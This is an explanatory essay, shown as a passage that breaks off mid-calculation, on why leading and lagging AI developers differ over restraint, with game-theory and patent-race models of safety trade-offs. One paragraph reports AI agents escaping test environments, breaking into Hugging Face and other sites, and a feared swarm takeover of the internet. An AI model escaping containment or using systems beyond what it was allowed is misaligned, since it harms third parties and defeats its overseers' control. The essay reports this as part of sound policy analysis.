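# Why leaders and laggards in an AI race differ in their willingness to accept restraint

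## What leaders and laggards give up when they accept limits

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI systems first. Since at least 2023, people inside and outside the industry have proposed that the competitors slow down, because the systems may be dangerous and safety work takes time. But a limit that delays the leader by a few months may end a laggard's chance of catching up, while another limit may hurt the leader more. The two can therefore disagree about what is fair even when they agree about the danger. Naval and nuclear powers had the same problem in the twentieth century.

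Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). A few days later, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's call by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

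A country that is behind can reject a slowdown and still worry about AI's risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security had published an essay on six principal risks from AI that same weekend. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the reporters that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety looks like with a country that restricts its computing power. Beijing may therefore have been rejecting the slowdown, the chip controls or the combination, and we can't tell which from this episode alone.

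### Safety, speed and other people's accidents

Safety work uses time and money that a developer could have spent on capability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists testing, research into social effects, delayed releases and projects that a careful company has to abandon among the burdens of developing AI responsibly. Safety measures can also reduce performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed. A developer cuts corners when it gives up this kind of safety to develop faster or improve performance.

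How tempting it is to refuse limits depends on how much being first is worth. A first mover can patent its methods or keep them secret, lock in customers, and secure scarce chips and researchers. A late mover can use the leader's research for free and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues grant that in many markets this may be the bigger advantage. They also doubt that the race must end, since companies may keep trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely.

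An AI accident can hurt more than the company that caused it, so each developer has an interest in the others' caution, and a weaker interest in its own. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also took over a German software wiki as a message board and got into a parks app in New South Wales. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that happened, even a rival that had tested its own systems very carefully would suffer along with everyone else.

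### What a lead is

The *leader* is the company or state with the most advanced technology at a given time. A *laggard*, a term used here without blame, is a rival that is behind but still competing. Who leads depends on which race is meant. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on one widely used index in October 2026, so there was hardly a leader among American companies. Among countries, the United States led. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

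The *lead* is how far ahead the leader is, measured in either capability or months. Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose by about 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) were 8 points behind the best closed ones, a gap Epoch AI put at four months. That implies a pace of roughly 24 points a year. At the older pace, 8 points would have been a lead of nearly seven months. So when the whole field speeds up, the same lead in points amounts to fewer months.

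A gap measured in months is also ambiguous. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the laggard is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time until the laggard reaches the leader's present level. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on a rival index weighted towards everyday coding and agent tasks. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 8.8 months after its release in April.

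A leader considering whether to stop alone needs the forward-looking figure, because it gives the *catch-up time*, the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead of a laggard that keeps going. This figure is also the less certain of the two because it is a forecast.

A leader can also be ahead in resources. Parrack puts the American lead at a few months in research and about nine to one in computing power, and thinks the lead in computing power is the one that matters.

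*Restraint* here means any accepted limit on the speed or extent of development, such as a pause, a ceiling or a required safety test. *Pacing*, the word Amodei and others adopted in 2026, is milder and means developing no faster than safety work can keep up.

### Four limits on unequal rivals

Suppose the leader scores 100 on some capability scale, the laggard scores 90, and each gains 2 points a month. The leader is 10 points, or five months, ahead. The four agreements below all start from this position.

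- A freeze at present levels stops both sides where they stand.
- An equal ceiling above both lets each climb to 110 and no further.
- A fixed ratio holds some countable resource, say the chips each side uses for research, in its present proportion. (A ratio of capability scores would mean little, since the zero of such a scale is arbitrary.) Suppose both sides halve their chips, and that this halves their speed.
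- A pause for the leader lasts until the laggard arrives at 100, after which both go on as before.

| Limit | Leader after 10 months | Laggard after 10 months | Lead | Points given up, leader / laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 110 | 10 points, 5 months | 0 / 0 |
| Freeze | 100 | 90 | 10 points, with no catching up while it lasts | 20 / 20 |
| Equal ceiling at 110 | 110 | 110 | none | 10 / 0 |
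| Fixed ratio, both at half speed | 110 | 100 | 10 points, 10 months | 10 / 10 |
| Leader pauses until the laggard arrives | 110 | 110 | none | 10 / 0 |

The freeze looks the most even-handed, since it takes 20 points from each side. It also makes the present ranking permanent, an effect known as *lock-in*. The fixed ratio does much the same while letting both sides move, and it doubles the lead in months. (A different ratio, one more generous to the laggard than the present one, would have a different effect, which is why negotiators fight over the number.)

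After ten months, the ceiling and the leader's pause both leave the leader and the laggard level at 110. Under the ceiling, the leader stays ahead until the tenth month, and from then on neither can go past 110. Under the pause, nobody advances the frontier for five months while the laggard catches up, and the two then race closely with no limit.

A *catch-up guarantee* is a term in an agreement that lets or helps the laggard close the gap with the leader. An equal ceiling has one built in, because the laggard can keep advancing until it reaches the limit. A freeze would need an extra clause, perhaps on access to chips or on shared technology.

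Real rivals would not match the table exactly. Even with equally good models, a country with nine times the computing power could run about nine times as many copies of them, as Parrack notes, so the leader gives up less at the ceiling than the scores suggest. But the leader gives up more if the laggard can steal its models or train its own on their outputs, because the lead that an agreement was meant to preserve may then disappear quickly.

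### Equilibria, prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games

Game theory addresses whether rivals would keep any such agreement. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium that they all dislike.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. If an AI race has this structure, an unenforced promise to stop is worth little, because each side would do better by breaking it.

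In a *coordination game*, each player's best choice is to match the other's. The most common version in this debate is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt rabbit, and the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hunt stag.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the players think a catastrophe is. In its model, the side that builds superintelligent AI first gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. But with probability *q* the winner loses control of its system, and then both sides lose *D*. If neither builds, both get zero. Building while the rival holds back is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *W* is 10 and *D*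 is 90, the threshold is 10%. At a risk of 5%, building alone is worth +5, so each side is tempted to build even if the other holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worth −10, and the game is a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to build if it can be sure that the other won't.

That version gives both sides an equal chance of winning. A footnote says that if one side is the favourite, it may prefer a race to a mutual halt when the risk is low. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the other numbers stay the same, a race at 5% risk is worth +1.2 to the leader and −10.2 to the laggard, so only the laggard would prefer a halt. At 20% risk, the race is worth −13.2 to the leader and −22.8 to the laggard, so both prefer a halt, and the laggard gains more from it.

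This is close to the opposite of what happened in September 2026, when the leader asked for restraint and the laggard refused. One reason may be that the halt in this model comes before anyone has built anything of value, locks nobody into second place, and includes no chip controls.

### Four claims

Arguments about who should accept restraint rest on four claims, none of them obviously true.

The most hopeful possibility is that a secure leader spends more on safety. Askell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on open-ended research races, note that the larger the lead, the less reason the front-runner has to trade safety for speed. A leader six months ahead can spend a month on a safety test and still be ahead. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the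 American lead over China.

Some also suspect that the leader gains more from an agreement because it gets to stop while ahead. Amodei promised that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen that lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Judging by the table, the leader does gain more from a freeze, but not from an equal ceiling.

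The third claim is that the laggard will not sign without a catch-up guarantee. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But their remedy includes a threat to throttle China if it won't make a mutual deal, which suggests the claim could fail because a laggard might sign under pressure. It might also sign because it fears the technology more than it minds coming second.

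A laggard that watches the gap grow may decide to gamble, steal or sabotage. It would have some reason to, because a company far enough ahead could use its position to undermine its competitors, as Askell and colleagues mention. Many people nonetheless believe that a wider lead calms the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if the race is tight, any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable, since either side could break out and win.

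The third and fourth claims conflict in practice. Chip controls widen the lead, while a laggard that wants a catch-up guarantee is asking for roughly the opposite. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports both coordination with China and continued export controls, which can work only if at least one of the two claims is weaker than it sounds.

In a formal model, a researcher can widen the lead while holding everything else fixed, and so find exactly which assumptions make a claim true. The model can't show that those assumptions fit Anthropic or China, and in the example above, changing one number was enough to reverse the leader's preference. In an experiment, a researcher can randomly assign who starts ahead, which is the cleanest way to learn how being ahead affects people, but the players usually risk a small sum of money rather than a company or a country. Arms talks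 between states had real stakes, but there have been few of them, and the two sides differed in geography and allies as well as in strength. Missiles also don't help design their successors, as AI systems can.

Today's AI companies and governments offer direct evidence about the actors and technology in question, but their statements about restraint are also part of how they compete. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their risks. By September 2026 the models were far stronger, and Anthropic had gone from trailing OpenAI to beating it. Either change could explain his new position on a slowdown, and public statements aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

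## How a lead pays for safety in one-shot race models

A developer with a large enough lead can take some precautions and still win the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much caution a given lead allows. Several later models of AI races build on their model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

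A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so both are measured in the same unit. A lead of one unit of capability exactly offsets going from no precautions to full safety. A lead of 0.2 therefore offsets a fifth of the time full safety takes, however many months that is.

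### The rule for two teams

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The laggard's AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays only if

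*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford safety of up to *D*/*e* without tempting the laggard to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, the full rule is min(1, *D*/*e*), which matches the result in the paper. At an enmity of 0.8 it gives:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
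| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.20 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.25. The laggard could then win only by choosing safety below 0.05, and winning that way would be worth slightly less to it than the 0.05 it gets by losing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with safety of just under 0.3, which would be worth much more to it than the 0.1 it would get by losing.

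A lead of 0.8 is enough for full safety, and a larger lead adds nothing more. The laggard's payoff also rises as it falls further behind, because at this level of enmity a disaster is worse for the laggard than coming second.

How far a real lead would go depends on what safety costs. Suppose that full safety takes five years of slowdown (Lifland expects many) and that the leader has the average American lead over China of seven months. The lead is then about 0.12, which at an enmity of 0.8 pays for safety of only about 0.15. If full safety took five months, the same lead would pay for all of it. (Both figures assume, as in the model, that each step towards full safety costs the same amount of time.)

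Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. A lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.25 at an enmity of 0.8, and 0.5 at an enmity of 0.4. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that developers can lower the effective enmity by promising to give away part of the prize. Suppose the winner donates half to causes that every team values, at 60% of what the same money would be worth to the team if it won it. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.8 then works like an enmity of 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.4. But a leader whose lead already allows full safety gains no extra safety by donating.

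A government could also create the lead by subsidizing one developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that a large enough subsidy lets that developer win the race and still reach any level of safety.

This assumes that a leader with room to be safe wants to use it. In the original model it always does, because the only drawback of safety is slower development. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis by Currie (2026), uses the same race rules, but riskier development also brings more economic growth. A leader that is far enough ahead then chooses the level of risk a benevolent planner would, which with Currie's numbers gives only a 67% chance of survival. With half the lead needed for this, the chance drops to about 25%.

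### What the teams know about each other

The leader can follow the *D*/*e* rule only if it knows how far ahead it is. When two teams each know only their own capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability *c* chooses safety of *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses safety of 0.5, whether its rival is at 0.7 or at 0.1. If it knew its rival's capability, it would choose 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second.

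Teams may not know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, every team chooses the same level of safety, *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is high, differences in capability tend to be large compared with how much safety slows a team down.

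Their formulas give these average risks of disaster at an enmity of 0.8:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Its own capability | 63% | 27% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% | 79% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every column. If teams know their own capabilities, whether they should reveal them to each other depends on *μ*. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous winner is possible only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if a strong rival is just behind. As *μ* grows, the probability that every team is weak falls faster than the probability that the top two are close, so keeping capabilities private is safer when *μ* is large.

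With public capabilities, adding teams doesn't change how much safety a given lead pays for, because only the nearest rival matters. But the more teams there are, the closer the best two are likely to be. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. (When capabilities are private and *μ* is very high, extra teams can reduce the risk, since a weak winner becomes less likely.)

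### When a small lead decides the race

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption because luck matters in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by *k*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and nearly 100% if *m* is 60. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is a refinement of an old one.

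Adding luck also resolves an ambiguity in the derivation above. A laggard that is certain to lose has no reason to care about its own safety, so it might as well take no precautions, and the leader could then choose safety of at most *D* without losing the race. A laggard with even a small chance of winning does care. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as luck disappears, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e* and the laggard's approaches 1 − *e* times that.

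A developer needs less of a lead to be careful when the race is less decisive. In the original model, two exactly level rivals take no precautions. When luck also affects who wins, the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use imply that level rivals choose safety of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race and *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, that means full safety if *m* is 2.5 or less, 0.42 if *m* is 6 and 0.04 if *m* is 60.

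Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should reveal their capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety to win when they learn they are close. Openness reduces danger in less decisive races and increases it in more decisive ones. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the two effects balance when decisiveness, *m*, is about 6.

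The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, when the two sides were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about long-range missiles without showing them. The Americans, believing they were behind, built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 such missiles to the Soviets' 4. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme and set off no race. These cases show what the mechanism might look like, but they are a weak test of it, since the paper uses one hand-picked case for each combination of gap and secrecy. The missile case also differs from the model because the danger was a larger arsenal rather than an unsafe design.

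In the races described so far, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each side then takes the full loss of speed from its own caution, while part of the benefit depends on what the other side does. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, neither knows its capability, and enmity is 0.8, then by their formula each side chooses 40% less safety than when only the winner's safety matters, unless safety was already at the maximum in that case. Other models examine when the laggard would deploy a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this depends partly on how hostile the rivals are.

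### Splitting an industry among more firms

A new competitor may bring its own chips and researchers, or it may take them from existing firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the second case, in which firms share a fixed pool of resources and each divides its share between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

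They also find that firms expect to gain from building the AI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect building it to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

The same critical number of firms determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AI safer. The extra resources always make AI arrive sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety as well as speed. With many firms, they can make it less safe. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with two or three developers, even if it would help in an industry with many.

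### What one restrained lab achieves

A developer whose lead is too small to allow much safety work could still slow down and hope that its rivals follow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much that would achieve among three equal labs. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research, while the share for safety stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins only 55% of the time.

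In the base case, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. The labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats the top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calibrates the model of the contest so that the labs choose 50%. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

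If only one lab slows to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. If one lab instead slows to 10%, its rivals slow only to 46%, and the industry gets 30% of the benefit of a common rule at 10%.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. But with three or more labs, the better odds also bring a rival closer to an even chance of winning, where a little extra speed changes its odds the most, and this gives it a reason to speed up. For small cuts in speed, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value a lab keeps without it, where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if the prize is smaller. The threshold is zero with two labs, so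 the rival always slows down. It is 3 with three labs and 8 with four.

Gan's base case has three labs and a prize of exactly 3, so rivals don't respond to a very small cut. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, and told UChicago Harris that a credible commitment by one firm to slow down should make its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down in response to large cuts, but they still do most of the racing.

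In Gan's model, labs race harder when there are more of them and when arriving early matters more. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four, even though Gan holds constant the danger that the whole industry creates at any given speed. With three labs, halving the importance of arriving early cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. These figures depend heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

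Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then gain a lead by going faster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, level rivals also have no lead to give up for safety, but they can still win by cutting corners. The two results are compatible because developers in both models are careful when recklessness can't change who wins, as when one has a very long lead. Actual publication would work less well, because labs would delay it or keep some of their research private.

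None of Gan's three labs is a leader, so the 27% is an estimate of what restraint achieves among equals. The original model has a leader, but its lead is fixed before the race begins. The leader can't invest in a bigger lead, and the laggard can't shrink it by copying or stealing. In both models, each side moves only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual race to the bottom, in which each team trims its safety a little in response to the others, but they calculate only where it ends. Gan's labs can respond to a rival's pledge, but only by picking one research share for the whole period. A real leader five months ahead could pause for two, watch what the laggard did and then resume, but neither model includes that option.

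## When the laggard takes the greater risk

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied races in which rivals can respond to each other's progress. They have mostly studied these as patent races, in which firms pay for research until one makes a discovery and wins the patent.

### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains the basic idea with a running race. Running is painful, especially at speed. A runner who starts well behind may decide the effort is futile and give up, and the leader can then jog to the finish.

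*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models this as a game between two firms. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step towards the discovery, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only when the period ends. If the firms are level and near the finish, both take two steps at a time. If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the other slows to one step at a time.

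A firm that is one step behind may still try to catch up. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader has one step to go and the laggard has two. In equilibrium, the laggard drops out 60% of the time and otherwise takes two steps. The leader takes two steps 40% of the time to guard against the laggard catching up. The leader expects to gain 7 and the laggard nothing. If both firms had one step to go, each would take two steps and expect to gain 2.

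The laggard keeps trying only because it might get ahead, either through luck or because the leader can't see what it is doing. The shorter the delay in observing a rival, the smaller the gap at which the laggard gives up. As the delay approaches zero, even a tiny head start decides the race, because the leader can respond whenever the laggard speeds up.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, add luck to the research itself. They find that the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Vickers's thesis has a worked example in which the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages wins a prize worth 1. Effort is the rate at which a firm completes stages. When the leader has one stage left, the results are:

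| Laggard's remaining stages | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

The leader works more than twice as hard as a laggard two stages behind, but only a quarter as hard as it would against a level rival. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also finds that both firms step up their research if the laggard catches up. Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that tied players made the most effort on average, but *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind.

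Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on more than distance. Using an earlier model without luck, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that who wins also depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm that values the prize enough can drive out a rival that is closer to the finish.

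If AI developers gain speed by cutting corners, these results suggest, like the one-shot model, that a close race is the most dangerous kind. But firms in patent-race models pay for their own effort and endanger nobody else. They also can't choose between a dependable method and a long shot, and that choice matters most to the side that is behind.

### Gambling from behind

Suppose a race has one round left. The laggard is three steps behind, and the leader is about to take one more step. If the laggard uses a dependable method that also yields one step, it is certain to lose. If it uses a method that yields five steps one time in five and nothing otherwise, its average progress is the same, but it wins 20% of the time. The leader is already winning, so it does not need to take that gamble.

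Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in a race with no fixed end chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* similarly finds that a follower is more likely to take the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play It Safe?*, find a similar pattern without a finish line. In their model, rivals' income at each moment depends on how far ahead or behind they are, and patient players take risks when well behind and play safe when well ahead.

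A laggard may even accept worse odds of success to do something different from the leader. If it copies the leader's approach, the two tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays behind. In Cabral's model (*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, 2000), the laggard therefore chooses a less promising path than the leader's, so on average it falls further behind.

These laggards gamble, whereas those in the patent races gave up because quitting saved them money. The players here mostly choose how to use their resources rather than how much to spend, so a laggard with a fixed research budget has no reason to stop.

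The laggard also risks less in these models than it would with dangerous AI. If its gamble fails in the models, it loses a race that it was probably going to lose anyway. A failed gamble with dangerous AI could hurt the laggard much more than losing would, and hurt everyone else too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but whether a rational laggard would do the same depends on how bad it considers losing compared with a disaster.

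### Three levels of knowledge

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study that choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has made public. The paper is a draft from November 2022 that its authors mark as preliminary, and no journal version seems to have followed. (The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in 2024, shares an author with it but is a different model.)

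Two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both can see the levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology up to its own level. *Full* deployment means using the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 2 can also deploy *partially*, using a version that is only as powerful as a level-1 state's best but that it understands better. If neither state wins and there is no disaster, each has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period.

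A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. Below level 3, full deployment is more likely to cause a disaster than partial deployment is. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology, so it can deploy safely and win. If both states deploy in the same period, the one using the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. The second state gets its turn only if the first achieves nothing.

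The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity, and both get −1 after a disaster. Enmity is always below 1 here, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The paper compares a *gap*, in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, with a *tie*, in which both are at level 2. Where the game has several equilibria, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so its results are best cases.

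In the main illustration, full deployment has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and partial deployment 1%. A level-2 state's full deployment ends the race, by victory or disaster, 25% of the time. Each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. The variables are enmity and *low-tech performance*, the chance that a level-1 version ends the race. If low-tech performance is 14%, the laggard's attempt wins 3% of the time, causes a disaster 11% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The leader can deploy an equally powerful version that wins 13% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time.

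Working through the rules with these values gives the following chances that the race eventually ends in disaster:

| Enmity | Laggard's choice in a gap | Risk starting from a gap | Risk starting from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Wait | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploy fully | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.1, winning isn't worth even a small risk, so both states wait until one of them reaches level 3. At 0.5, the leader deploys partially and the laggard waits, hoping to catch up. If they are tied, both deploy partially.

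At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard gambles, even though its attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. An attempt that ends the race is worth −0.79 to the laggard on average, while waiting is worth −0.88 because the leader will probably win. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting is worth −0.52, so the laggard waits. With these values, the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79. If it reached level 2, it could compete much more safely, and the danger would drop.

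### When a tie is safer than a gap

The general rule, given in the paper's second proposition, depends on the product of enmity and low-tech performance. If the product is no more than twice the disaster risk of partial deployment, nobody deploys early and there is no danger. Above that threshold, a tie is riskier than a gap until the product passes a second threshold, after which the gap is riskier. A gap is therefore more dangerous only when both enmity and low-tech performance are high. The proof requires partial deployment to be safe enough, full deployment to be moderately risky, and knowledge to grow either slowly enough or quickly enough. The paper's calculations suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

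If tied states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, which is worth −*e*/2, where *e* is enmity. A partial deployment that ends the race is worth minus its share of disasters, or −0.01/0.14 in the example. Waiting is better as long as *e* is at most 0.02/0.14, which puts the first threshold at about 0.14.

The two kinds of mistake are far from equal in this example. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap is barely safer than a tie, because the leader deploys partially in both. The gap is clearly safer, at about 3% against 7%, only in a narrow band around an enmity of 0.15, where the leader would also rather wait. At high enmity, the gap is six times as dangerous as the tie. Other values would give other ratios, but here someone unsure about enmity would have more to fear from the gap.

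Under the paper's assumptions, even "high" performance gives the laggard less than a 4% chance of winning per attempt in this illustration. But the laggard can try again each period, and over the whole race it wins about 11% of the time at an enmity of 0.9, compared with about 3% if it waits at an enmity of 0.5.

If the laggard falls so far behind that its technology has almost no chance of winning, it stops taking reckless risks. As a hostile laggard catches up, the danger can therefore rise once a reckless attempt might work, then fall as the two draw level.

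### Why the one-shot result doesn't carry over

In the one-shot model with known capabilities, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard can win only by overtaking. In the repeated race, the laggard can try to win from behind, because the leader's partial deployment achieves nothing 86% of the time in the example, and each time that happens the laggard gets another chance. Two evenly matched rivals also have an alternative to taking no precautions, since each can now compete with a version of its AI that it understands.

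A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may hurry to end the race first. This doesn't happen in the example above, where full deployment is too dangerous for the little speed it adds. Suppose instead that the leader's full deployment ends the race 50% of the time and a level-1 version 30% of the time, with the same disaster risks and an enmity of 0.9. Ignoring any further growth in knowledge, the leader's expected loss is:

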